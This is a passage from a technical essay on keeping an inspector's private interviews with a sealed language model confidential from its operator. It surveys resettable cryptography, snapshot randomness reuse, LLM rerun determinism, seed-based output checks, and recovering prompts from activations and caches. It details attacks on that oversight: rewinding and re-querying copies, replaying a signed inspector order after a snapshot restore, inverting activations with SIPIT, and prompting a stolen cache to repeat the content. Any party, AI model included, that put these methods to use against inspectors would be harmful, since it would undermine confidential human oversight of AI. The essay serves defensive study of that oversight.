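Suppose the attacker seals the challenge 2 and the card's random number is again 3, so the reply is 6. If he rewinds the card to just after step 2 and sends 5, the challenge doesn't match the envelope and the card stops. He can reset the card to the beginning and seal 5 instead, but the random number will then be different, say 8. The card's reply is the remainder of 8 + 5 × 7 = 43, which is 10. When the attacker puts his two replies into the old formula, he gets (6 − 10)/(2 − 5), which works out to 5, not the secret 7.

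Bellare and colleagues prove that an attacker who can reset the card has hardly any advantage over one who attacks the original protocol without resets. To gain a larger advantage, the resetting attacker would have to break the commitment scheme or the pseudorandom function.

They also offer simpler designs without zero-knowledge proofs. In one, the reader sends a long random number and the card signs it. The signing method has to be deterministic and keep no changing state, because many ordinary methods use a random number for each signature, and an attacker who resets the card could get two signatures made with the same one. With a suitable method, an attacker can collect signatures on a million numbers of his choice and gain nothing unless the real reader sends one of them. If the reader's numbers are 128 bits long, the chance of that is about 3 in 10³³. In another design, the reader encrypts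 a random number and the card proves its identity by decrypting it.

The signing design works because a signature on one number is useless for any other. But a language model's answer about one failed test may reveal a good deal about the rest.

### Resetting the checker

An impostor could also reset the reader. Suppose the reader's random numbers repeat after a reset and its challenge turns out to be 3. The impostor resets it, sends 9 as the opening number, waits for the challenge, and replies 4. The reader accepts, although the impostor has never had the secret. This is the made-up conversation from earlier, and it succeeds because he now knows the challenge in advance.

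An overseer who runs her testing software on the operator's computers has the same problem. If the software chooses the same questions each time the operator restarts it, the model can have its answers ready.

Barak and colleagues showed how to build zero-knowledge protocols that stay reliable when the party being checked can reset the checker. These protocols need hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and the guarantee holds only against cheats with limited computing power. Zero-knowledge protocols that protect both sides from resets came later. Chung and colleagues credit Deng, Goyal and Sahai with the first, in 2009. Chung and colleagues' own version, from 2013, rests on a very modest assumption by the standards of the field. It needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

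### The same function on many inputs

Goyal and Sahai extended these ideas from proofs to computation in general. In secure two-party computation, each side has a private input, and both learn the result of a function of the two inputs but nothing more about the other's input. Goyal and Sahai proved that a card can securely compute any efficiently computable function with its user, even if the user can reset it. They also showed how to convert their protocols so that the card keeps no record between messages.

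Their definition of security allows the user to run the function as many times as he likes, each time with a different input of his own. No protocol could prevent this when the user can reset the card, so the definition requires only that he learn nothing beyond the results.

For some functions, the results alone reveal too much. Goyal and Sahai mention Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Suppose the card holds its owner's fortune in thousands of dollars, as a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The user enters 512 and learns whether the owner has at least that much. He resets the card, enters 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After ten runs he knows the exact figure, even though the protocol worked correctly each time.

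Other functions can safely run any number of times. Goyal and Sahai give the example of a card that signs documents without seeing their contents, provided the documents meet some condition. A user who resets the card gets more signatures on permitted documents, which he could have had anyway, but doesn't get the signing key. Goyal and Sahai suggest that repeated runs will often be acceptable when the card's input is a key and its output is something like a signature.

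A sealed language model that answers questions from anyone is closer to the millionaire's card. Secure computation could keep its weights and hidden instructions secret from the operator, but he could still ask it one question after another, each from the same starting state. This is hypothetical questioning, and the guarantee that he learns "only the answers" does not protect against it when the answers are what he wants.

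Goyal and Sahai also describe a protocol that gives the usual protection of a single run if the attacker can't reset the card, and the weaker guarantee if he can. Guaranteeing a limit on the number of runs requires something the attacker can't reset, such as a counter kept out of his reach.

### What one-time programs need from hardware

The one-time programs of Goldwasser and colleagues build such a limit into very simple hardware. Each device holds a pair of keys and releases only one of them, and scrambled software uses the released keys to compute the result. The scrambling builds on Andrew Yao's garbled circuit method.

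For example, a program might take two input bits and output 1 only if both are 1. The programmer makes a pair of random keys for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and stores each pair in its own device. She then writes down the output for each of the four input combinations, locks each output with the two keys for its combination, and shuffles the locked entries. A user who wants to try the inputs 1 and 0 takes the matching key from each device, and the two keys open one entry, which contains a 0. To try 1 and 1 as well, he would need the other key from the second device, but the device no longer releases it.

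A larger program consists of many such tables, and the entries in one table contain keys to the next. Goldwasser and colleagues had to strengthen Yao's method because on its own it protects only against users who follow the instructions.

The size of the scrambled program is a serious obstacle for language models, because the software would need a locked table for every elementary operation in the run. It would also need one device for each bit of the question. If a vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a question of 1,000 tokens needs 17,000 devices.

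Goldwasser and colleagues require very little of the hardware. They assume that an attacker never learns a key the device has not read and can't change the one-bit marker that shows whether the device has been used. The attacker may read the marker, and everything the device reads may leak at once. They contrast this with a shielded processor that decrypts a program as it runs. Such a processor uses its secret key at every step, so one leak can expose everything.

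However, the marker has to survive a power cut. If it went back to 0 like the memory of the cheap smart card, the user could collect the second key after a restart. Goyal, Ishai and colleagues built on these devices in *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, and Gupte and colleagues credit them with a version that stores only single bits in each device and is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. This approach still needs trustworthy hardware, and Stambler (2026) notes in *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* that hardware tokens are hard to build in practice and have had security flaws.

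### Quantum programs and running backwards

Quantum physics seems to offer a way to do without this hardware. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and reading one usually changes it. For instance, one can store two bits in a single quantum bit, or qubit, so that a reader can recover whichever bit she chooses with a probability of about 85%. Recovering that bit erases the information she would need for the other. A program stored in a quantum state might therefore become unusable after one run.

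Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, showed that quantum states alone are not enough. The problem is easiest to see with a deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same question. The attack, as Gupte and colleagues describe it, goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the program on his first question.
2. He reads the answer. Only one answer was possible, so reading it doesn't disturb the quantum state.
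3. He runs every step of the computation in reverse, which restores the program to its original state.
4. He asks the next question.

The attacker rewinds the program without copying it, so the no-cloning theorem does not prevent the attack. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila found that adding the memory devices of Goldwasser and colleagues solves the problem and also allows one-time versions of quantum computations, but this requires hardware again.

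Random answers make the attack harder. If a program could give any of a trillion answers to a question, reading the answer fixes one of them, and the attacker can no longer run the computation backwards to its starting state. Ben-David and Sattath used this to build a quantum token that signs one message of the holder's choice. Gupte and colleagues then gave a construction for all randomised functions, in which the user picks the question but not the random numbers. Its security proof assumes an idealised subroutine that everyone can run but nobody can look inside, and for many functions the proof guarantees very little.

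However, an answer can be random in some respects and certain in others. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that an attacker can read only the predictable part, reverse the computation and try another input. Suppose a language model always admits to the instruction about failed tests but words the admission in many ways. An attacker with a quantum version of the model could check only whether the reply is an admission, leave the wording unread, and run the model backwards. The random wording would not protect the one fact the operator wants. An answer that is nearly certain has almost the same weakness, because reading it disturbs the state only slightly.

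The same 2026 paper shows that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no general method can turn every randomised function into a one-time program that leaks as little as possible. If a function ignores its input, the programmer can draw one random answer in advance and store only that, which is extremely secure. A best-possible method would have to match that security for every such function, but no efficient procedure can always tell from the code whether a function ignores its input. The paper does give a best-possible method within a narrower class of one-time programs, where the user can test whether the program is back in its original state. This method works for all quantum computations, but again assumes an idealised subroutine.

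These one-time programs have no memory, whereas a conversation with a language model depends on what came before. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) deals with programs that carry a state from one question to the next, and its first example is restricted access to a powerful AI model. The aim is to let the user run the program on his own machine without being able to fork it or roll it back.

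The main tool is a quantum token that can sign only once and that even its maker can't copy. Roughly, each step uses up one token to approve the program's next state, so continuing from the same state in two different ways would take two signatures from one token. The starting token for a program limited to a million steps is only slightly larger than the one for a program limited to a thousand.

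Liu and colleagues prove this only with idealised subroutines and leave constructions without them to future work. Their security definition extends the earlier one for single runs, under which a question does not count if the attacker fully reverses the computation. An attacker can therefore probably still use the same trick on a step whose answer is certain.

Stambler proposes a one-time memory meant to be closer to something people could build. It stores each random secret in separate qubits, using one of two incompatible encodings. Reading the qubits correctly for one encoding destroys nearly all chance of guessing the secrets in the other, so the user can unlock only one of two messages. Stambler proves security against attackers who can use the scheme's hash function only in a non-quantum way. For attackers who can run quantum computations of limited length between those uses, he offers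 an informal argument and a conjecture.

### An attacker who can restart but not read

The defences against resetting assume that the attacker can restart the device but can't read its secrets. Bellare and colleagues describe an attacker who can't see inside a card with secure hardware, so he disconnects its battery to reset it. Without the secure hardware, he could read the secrets directly and would have no reason to reset the card.

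Under the standard definition, the extractor has the same access to the card as an attacker who can reset it, so proofs of knowledge can't survive resetting. Barak and colleagues also gave the extractor the card's program, which the attacker doesn't have. This let them construct proofs of knowledge that survive resetting, though only against provers with limited computing power. Someone who has the program can still extract the secret from it.

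An operator who holds the unencrypted weights and keys has everything that this extractor has. If the Schnorr card were an ordinary file, in practice he would read the secret, 7, directly from it. He could also read the key to the card's pseudorandom function, compute the random number 3, and work out the secret from a single reply. If the card answered the challenge 2 with 6, the secret would be (6 − 3)/2, which is 7 in remainders after division by 11.

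A sealed machine that runs a language model could use the card's defence and compute its random seed from a secret key and the inspector's message. An operator who restored the machine to an earlier state and resent the inspector's encrypted message would get the same encrypted reply and learn nothing new. But if he also had the unencrypted weights and hidden instructions, he could still run copies on another computer and question them using his own seeds.

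## Virtual machines and language models rerun from saved randomness

The Schnorr card leaked its secret because it reused a random number after a reset. Ordinary computers seem less exposed, since they keep collecting new randomness from events such as the timing of disk reads and network traffic. If a restored computer made new random choices immediately, an operator who rewound it would not get the same random number twice. Researchers have measured how far this holds for virtual machines and language models.

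A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, controlled by another program called the hypervisor. Its user can save a snapshot of everything in it, including the memory, and later resume from exactly that point. People use snapshots to back up the machine, recover from crashes, and undo the damage after a browser picks up malicious software.

### Browsers and servers restored from a snapshot

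*When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) first examines web browsers. At the time, a browser usually opened a secure connection by choosing a random secret, encrypting it with the website's public key and sending it. Both sides then computed their encryption keys from that secret and two numbers that anyone on the network could see. If a browser sent the same secret to two websites, the owner of one could decrypt any traffic he intercepted between the browser and the other site.

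Ristenpart and Yilek started each browser in a virtual machine, saved a snapshot, and visited a test server. Then they restored the snapshot and visited a different server. They did this three times for each browser under two hypervisors, VMware and VirtualBox. On Windows and Linux, Firefox sent both servers the same secret every time, unless the user moved the mouse far enough for Firefox to add new randomness. Chrome on Linux did the same if the user had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent both servers the same secret, though they sometimes sent the same secret to one server twice.

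The tests on web servers had a worse result. Before each connection, the Apache web server refreshed its random numbers with the time in seconds, a process number and part of its working memory. After a restore, all three could be the same as before, even the time, because the virtual machine's clock also went back. In the earliest trials, one of the experimenters watched that clock and connected when it reached the next minute.

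They then wrote a script that tried to connect ten times a second. They ran the server five times from one snapshot in each of six set-ups, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare for each.

| Hypervisor | Virtual clock corrected automatically | Real computer restarted between runs | Pairs that signed with the same random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
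| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 |

Correcting the clock didn't help under VirtualBox because the server started answering before the correction arrived. The samples are small, but an attacker needs only one matching pair. These servers signed with DSA, which needs a new random number for every signature. If two different messages are signed with the same number, an attacker can work out the signing key with much the same algebra that broke the Schnorr card, and then impersonate the website.

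### When the operating system repeats itself

Firefox and Apache had stored randomness before the snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek doubted that getting new random numbers from the operating system just before they were needed would be enough to solve this, because restoring a snapshot also resets the operating system's own supply.

Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues (2014), in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, tested whether a restored virtual machine would repeat its random numbers. Linux at that time collected randomness from the timing of hardware events in a small pool. It moved this data to a larger pool, and then to the pool that supplied programs, only under certain conditions. A restored machine could therefore gather new randomness while still giving programs old numbers.

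For each experiment, they took ten snapshots of an idle virtual machine, resumed each snapshot ten times, and read 512-bit random numbers from the resumed machine. They counted a repeat only when all 512 bits matched, which practically never happens by chance.

- With the larger pool well stocked, seven of the eight snapshots that worked under the hypervisor Xen repeated at least one number. The repeats lasted up to 1.7 seconds after the restore. VMware showed none.
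- With that pool nearly empty, every VMware snapshot repeated numbers for the full 30 seconds of the test, and Xen behaved similarly.
- When an ordinary program kept draining the pool, both repeated numbers for the full two minutes of the test.

Everspaugh and colleagues also tested how restored machines generate private encryption keys. With normal settings, one of 27 snapshots produced the same prime number in both of its runs, which is enough to work out the whole key. With a security feature that shuffles the layout of memory switched off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced identical private keys.

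Their tests of other systems were more limited. FreeBSD gave the same sequence a millisecond after each of three restores, but they didn't check how long the repetition lasted. One of the random number functions in Windows 7 did worse when they resumed a snapshot ten times and read one number a second for more than half an hour, with any two runs sharing at least a quarter of their 2,000 numbers.

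But a small random number generator for Linux's internal use produced no repeats in 10,000 restores under Xen, or in 50 under VMware. Each time it ran, it added the processor's cycle counter, a very fine clock, to its calculation. A restored machine never takes exactly the same time to reach the same step, so the counter's value differed after each restore, and so did the generator's output.

### An old message that passes as new

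Repeated random numbers can also make a machine accept an old message from its inspector. Suppose a sealed machine obeys an order from the inspector only if she signs it together with a random number the machine has just chosen. On Monday the machine chooses 58,213. The inspector signs "58,213: let the company's engineers read the log during the repair", and the company keeps a copy of her message.

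On Thursday, shortly before an interview, the company restores a snapshot from just before the machine chose Monday's challenge. The machine chooses 58,213 again, and the company resends Monday's message. The signature is genuine and the challenge matches, so the machine opens the log. The inspector then holds her interview while the engineers read along.

The company did not have to forge a signature or look inside the machine. A list of used challenges would not have stopped the company, because restoring the snapshot erases the latest entries. Longer challenges would not have helped either, since Linux repeated 512-bit numbers. A date on the order would have helped only if the machine had a clock that the company couldn't set. But if the machine had drawn a new 128-bit challenge on Thursday, Monday's message would have had about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of matching it.

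In Ristenpart and Yilek's tests, servers restored from a snapshot repeated a random number that should be different for every secure connection. They also repeated their half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Ristenpart and Yilek knew of no way to exploit this in the web's own security protocol, but it would defeat a protocol that relied on the random number alone to reject old messages.

### Repairs for restored machines

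Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a repair they call hedging. Before a program uses a random number R, it computes

R′ = HMAC(R, d)

and uses R′ instead. HMAC is a standard scrambling function, and d contains everything else that goes into the operation, such as the message and the signing key. If R repeats but the message is different, R′ is different too. The smart cards that computed their random numbers from incoming messages relied on the same principle. Hedged signatures remain impossible to forge even if an attacker chooses R. With hedged public-key encryption, a repeated R reveals only whether two messages are the same.

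Hedging takes little computing time and needs no change to anyone else's software. But it can't produce a fresh challenge if a restored machine picks the challenge before receiving anything new. In that case R and d are the same after every restore, so R′ is too.

Everspaugh and colleagues instead wrote a new generator for Linux, called Whirlwind. It includes the cycle counter and a count of requests in every output. When the machine resumes from a snapshot, Whirlwind also takes less than a millisecond to time a series of calculations whose duration varies unpredictably. They restored one snapshot 50 times and estimated that the generator had always reached its maximum of 1,024 bits of uncertainty before any program used it. For older machines that nobody could modify, they tried sending heavy network traffic to the machine after a restore. Even the heaviest traffic took 3.6 seconds to refresh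 the generator's randomness.

Whirlwind does this when Xen notifies a virtual machine that it has resumed. Linux gained a similar signal, vmgenid, in version 5.18. The Linux developer Jason Donenfeld (2022), in *is "premature next" a real world rng concern*, calls it probably the best general solution, because the machine can act immediately. But the hypervisor has to send the signal, and users of QEMU, a common hypervisor, had to switch it on themselves. This works well when the host wants the virtual machine to be secure, but an operator who wants the machine to repeat itself can leave the signal off.

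### Why one question got eighty answers

A language model may not repeat its choices exactly when rerun, although it should if it is restored with its seed, or at temperature 0 without the seed. In September 2025, Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition affects the result. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and a language model performs billions of additions for each token.

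The order of the additions changes because of other customers' requests. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the GPU splits long sums into pieces to add in parallel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that how the GPU splits a sum depends on the size of the batch. Someone who sends the same question at a busy time and a quiet time may therefore get different answers.

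Many engineers had blamed the differing outputs on the GPU's parallel processors, which finish in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines' objection that a language model's calculations usually contain no step where that order matters. Batch size also affects models that run on other kinds of processor. Thinking Machines then rewrote the main operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, all 1,000 completions were then identical.

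Even without this fix, rerun replies tend to match the originals for a long stretch before they differ. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model and then repeated them on a busy server, with 512 tokens per reply. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some replies matched to the end. Once a token changed, the rest of the reply usually diverged quickly.

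### The price of an exact rerun

Forcing the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order slows it down. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second while handling eleven ordinary requests. When one of them required repeatable output, the server switched the whole batch to the slower operations, and the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42 generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. The server reprocesses a short stretch of new tokens, typically 32 to 64, in a batch of fixed size, so that it always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the server rewinds the reply to the last token that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no rewinding. Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check, so an operator can limit the extra computation to those that do, such as requests made during an inspector's interview.

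An operator with a fixed type of GPU can also use a system like EigenAI, whose developers reported the 10,000 matching runs. All of these methods remove differences caused by rounding, but they can't recover a seed the operator never had.

### Checking a text against a seed

Checking where a text came from doesn't require an exact rerun. DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues developed to audit AI providers, works even when the provider and the checker use different hardware. It relies on the Gumbel-Max trick, a common way of picking tokens. The model gives each possible token a score, and the program adds a random number computed from the seed to each score and picks the token with the highest total.

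Suppose a model sampling at temperature 1 gives "Yes" a score of 3.0 and "No" a score of 2.0. The seed adds 0.2 to "Yes" and 1.7 to "No", so the totals are 3.2 and 3.7 and the model should output "No". A checker with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat this calculation. If the provider's text has "Yes" instead, that token has a shortfall of 0.5, the gap between its total and the highest one. Rounding differences are usually much smaller than that, so they matter only when the totals are nearly tied. The checker averages the shortfalls over the whole text, counting each matching token as zero.

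Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the tokens matched when the checker had the right seed and when it had the wrong one.

| Model | Right seed | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97% to nearly 100%, depending on the hardware | 85% |

The wrong seed does so well because one token is often much more likely than the others, whatever the random numbers are. Ten tokens are therefore too few to tell reliably whether a seed is right. For the largest of the three models, the method separated right seeds from wrong ones almost perfectly with 100 tokens, and the measured separation was complete with 300.

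### What outsiders gain

Customers have good reason to want such checks. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that degraded its answers for weeks before the company found it. In November 2025 they also ran a small audit at temperature 0, so they needed no seed. They sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and collected about half a million tokens from each.

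Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the compressed version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with older built-in instructions, which probably explains much of their difference. The audit can therefore show that a company's set-up differs from the reference, but not that its service is worse.

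The checker also needs the weights, so ordinary customers can't use the check on closed models. A dishonest provider could pass it by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0. To check normal service at higher temperatures, customers would have to choose the seed or learn it afterwards.

Still, rerunning a model takes far less computing time than the main alternative, a cryptographic proof that a computer ran a particular model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 18 days to produce the proofs for a reply of 2,000 tokens.

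*EigenAI* describes a way for outsiders to check a model's output by rerunning it exactly, without making the conversation public. The customer signs a request that specifies the model, software, type of GPU and seed. The operator runs it, encrypts the request and reply, and publishes them with a signed receipt. If someone disputes the result within a set period, a group of verifiers repeats the run inside enclaves and compares the outputs byte by byte. Several parties each hold part of the decryption key and release their parts only to enclaves that run approved software. An operator caught cheating loses a deposit.

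This arrangement has two drawbacks for private oversight. It creates a lasting record that the key holders could decrypt if enough of them colluded. And an operator who encrypts the request and reply after running the model can read both first, unless his own machine is sealed too.

### An operator with a guessed transcript

A company can use the same test against an inspector. Suppose it has the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed from an interview, and an informant gives it what he says is the transcript. The model's part is 100 tokens long. Assume, in line with the measurements above, that tokens match 99% of the time with the right seed and 80% of the time with a wrong one, and treat each token as independent. If 99 of the 100 match, the evidence favours the interview's seed over any other by

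(0.99/0.80)⁹⁹ × (0.01/0.20) ≈ 70 million to 1

An informant without the seed could hardly have invented a text that fits it so well, so the inspector can no longer plausibly deny that the transcript is real. The seed plays the same role as the random number that let a voter prove her vote to a buyer.

The company can't use the test to find out which of its guesses is right. If the company makes up a question and generates the reply with the interview's seed, the reply will fit that seed whether or not the inspector asked the question.

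Without the seed, the company can measure only how probable the text is under the model, which hardly distinguishes one plausible reply from another. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, texts produced with the checker's seed and with a different seed had the same average score on this measure, to two decimal places. Keeping the seed secret therefore protects the inspector's ability to deny a particular transcript.

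The seed also has to be hard to guess. Suppose the program takes it from the clock in whole seconds, much as Apache took part of its randomness. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so if the company knows the questions and has seen one long reply, it can test every seed for that day. It runs the model over the text once to get the scores, then reuses them with each seed's random numbers. Once it finds the seed that fits, it can generate the model's other replies from the same interview.

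### Whether rounding protects privacy

Rounding differences do little to protect a private exchange. If all 80 completions in the Thinking Machines test had been equally likely, there would have been about 6.3 bits of uncertainty about which one a customer received, compared with 128 bits or more for a typical encryption key. Anyone who ran the prompt 1,000 times would probably have seen the version that another customer received. Many of the versions probably shared a long opening, so the part that answered the question may have been identical.

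There is also less of this uncertainty in an interview than in a busy public service. If a machine serves only the inspector, other customers' requests can't change the batch size. On a shared server, the operator can log the batch sizes or use a method such as LLM-42. Rounding helps the inspector only if the operator took none of these steps and wants the exact wording of a long reply.

### Random numbers from outside the machine

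True randomness would protect better, but only if it reached the model without the operator learning or controlling it. An operator who can read the machine's memory while it runs can copy the random numbers as they arrive, whatever their source. Everspaugh and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that a malicious hypervisor could spy on a virtual machine's pools of randomness.

A sealed machine can keep its random numbers secret, but the operator still handles any that come from outside. Whirlwind can take an extra 128 bytes of randomness from the host after each restore, and a dishonest host can send the same bytes again instead of new ones.

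Encryption doesn't prevent the operator from reusing old random numbers. Suppose he restores a machine to its state on Monday, and it requests random numbers from the inspector's server, which signs and encrypts its answer. The operator can block the request and deliver the answer he recorded on Monday. The machine could detect that this answer is old only if its request contained a new challenge. But because it is back in Monday's state, it can't generate a new challenge without the fresh randomness it is requesting.

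Timing from the cycle counter prevented repeats in thousands of restores, but the hosts in those tests were not trying to cause them. A hostile host decides when the machine runs and may control the clock it reads. The operator may also have a readable copy of the snapshot. Everspaugh and colleagues estimated how hard it would then be to predict the output of Linux's random number generator after a restore under Xen. By their minimum estimates, the first number required no guessing. The second, generated less than two milliseconds after the restore, required about a million guesses, which an ordinary computer can make almost instantly.

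The best place for the source of randomness is on the chip, inside the seal. An operator can restore the machine's memory, but he can't make a physical process repeat. Many processors already include a random number generator based on such a process, and Linux mixed its output into every random number when one was available. Everspaugh and colleagues tested without it, partly because people doubt generators whose designs they can't inspect. If the generator is sound and the seal holds, the machine generates a new challenge after every restore, and Monday's signed order no longer works. The operator can still question copies to learn what the model tends to say.

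The inspector could still use DiFR to check that the reply came from the right model. The sealed machine would draw its seed from the chip's generator and encrypt it to her along with the reply, so the operator would never have the seed. To run the check, she would need the weights, or the help of someone who has a copy and whom she trusts to see the transcript.

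## Recovering a private exchange from a copied model state

In the interview example, a copy of the model from that morning could not tell the company what the inspector asked in the afternoon. A copy made during or after the interview is different, because it may contain traces of the conversation. The company would have three places to look:

- **Context and cache.** The text of the interview, and the results computed from it, may still be in memory or storage.
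- **Memory file.** The model, or the software around it, may have written notes about the interview.
- **Weights.** Someone may have trained the model afterwards on the transcript, or on text based on it.

If nobody saved the context or the cache, wrote notes on the exchange or trained the model on it, the weights hold no record of it, and better methods of analysing them won't find one.

A company that still has the context can read it. Recovering the exchange is harder when the company has deleted the text but kept some of the numbers computed from it, or when a sealed machine sends those numbers outside.

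### From activations back to words

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many of the steps, taken alone, lose information. For example, a step that rescales its input to a standard size gives the same result for (1, 2) and (2, 4). One might therefore expect two different prompts to sometimes produce the same activations, making it impossible to tell which prompt was used.

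Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this practically never happens in transformers, the design behind most current language models. If s and s′ are two different prompts, θ is the weights, and r is the list of activations at the last token, then with probability 1

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the two lists as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all possible weights or only on a vanishingly thin set, like a line on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Developers start training from random weights, which have no chance of being in that thin set, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary training never moves the weights into it.

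The proof doesn't account for the rounding computers do, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for two prompts with matching activations. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, on models including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found no matches. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches.

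*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only if the search for the original input is limited to real text. A search through arbitrary numerical inputs may find one that gives the right output but is quite unlike the original, so the models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense.

Nikolaou and colleagues propose SIPIT, a method that searches only real text, one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is just "who", "hid" and "tests", each activation is a single number, and the company has copied the activations 4.1, 7.3 and 2.6.

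1. The company runs its own copy of the model on each word alone. "Who" gives 4.1, so it is the first word.
2. It runs "who who", "who hid" and "who tests". The activations for the second word are 5.0, 7.3 and 6.2, so the second word is "hid".
3. It tries the three words again after "who hid" and finds the one that gives 2.6.

This takes at most 9 attempts, although there are 27 possible three-word messages. The difference is far greater in a real model. Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token messages, but SIPIT needs at most 320,000 attempts. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses the mismatch from each attempt to choose which token to try next.

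Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using GPT-2 Small. SIPIT recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, whereas trying tokens in random order took over an hour. On compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each. At that rate, recovering a 1,000-token interview would take about 15 hours on one GPU.

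Ten of the 100 GPT-2 prompts were random strings of tokens, and SIPIT recovered those too. So if the company had copied the activations, it could recover an inspector's question even if she had added thirty random words to make it hard to guess. The same method recovers the model's reply, because the reply is also part of the context.

To use SIPIT, the company needs the model's weights and the activations from one layer for every token in the text. The proof implies that the last token's activations alone identify the whole prompt, but nobody has an efficient way to recover a prompt from them. The copied numbers also have to be fairly accurate. In the example, the two closest candidates for the second word gave 6.2 and 7.3, so SIPIT is guaranteed to choose correctly only if the error in the copied number is below 0.55, half the gap between them. Someone could also build a model to defeat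 the method, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting numbers.

### Partial traces

A company with activations for only a few tokens could try to describe those activations instead of recovering the exact words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary prose. Its training rewards descriptions from which a program can reconstruct the activations.

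*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how reliable such descriptions are. A scoring model compared the true description of a conversation's activations with descriptions of other activations, and picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activations with one to four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company might therefore learn that the interview was about failed tests and still be wrong about what the model admitted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that more training can make the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks.

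The probabilities from which a model picks its next token are another partial trace of the exchange. If a prompt asks for an answer in French, French words become more likely across the vocabulary, even if the model has output only one token. Nikolaou and colleagues recount that Morris and colleagues in 2023 trained a separate model to turn one such list of probabilities into the text of the prompt. Nazir and colleagues in 2025 used several successive lists and recovered more prompts exactly. These methods are approximate and come with no guarantees, but they make a log of probabilities a risk even if it contains none of the inspector's words.

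### A cache stored outside the seal

The key-value cache holds numbers for every token, as SIPIT requires, and operators have good reasons to store it. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) says that services almost always leave it unencrypted, because it often takes up gigabytes and encrypting it would slow the model too much. Even services that run the model in an enclave may move the cache outside for speed, which lets the host read the cache although it can't see the computation.

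Luo and colleagues describe three ways to recover the text from the cache and the weights. One is to solve the model's equations backwards. For example, if a token started as two numbers and the cache stored their sum, 9, and their difference, 5, the token would have to be (7, 2). But most newer models save space by storing fewer numbers per token. If the cache stored only the sum, both (7, 2) and (6, 3) would fit. The method also works well only on the first layer, because later layers mix each token with the ones before it.

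The second method, the collision attack, avoids both problems. Like SIPIT, it runs a copy of the model on possible next tokens and looks for the closest match with the stolen cache. It tests these tokens in batches, starting with those to which the model assigns a high probability. When one token's mismatch is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch, the search accepts that token and moves on.

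In the third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model, adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content", and lets the copy continue. This resembles hypothetical questioning, except that the copy has the real interview in its context.

Luo and colleagues defend the cache by scrambling it with secret matrices, in a way the model can reverse, and shuffling each block into a new random order. In their tests, this reduced the reconstructed text to noise and mostly added less than 1% to the response time. The defence would protect the inspector only if the matrices stayed inside the seal, since an operator who had them could unscramble the cache.

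### Models that compress their history

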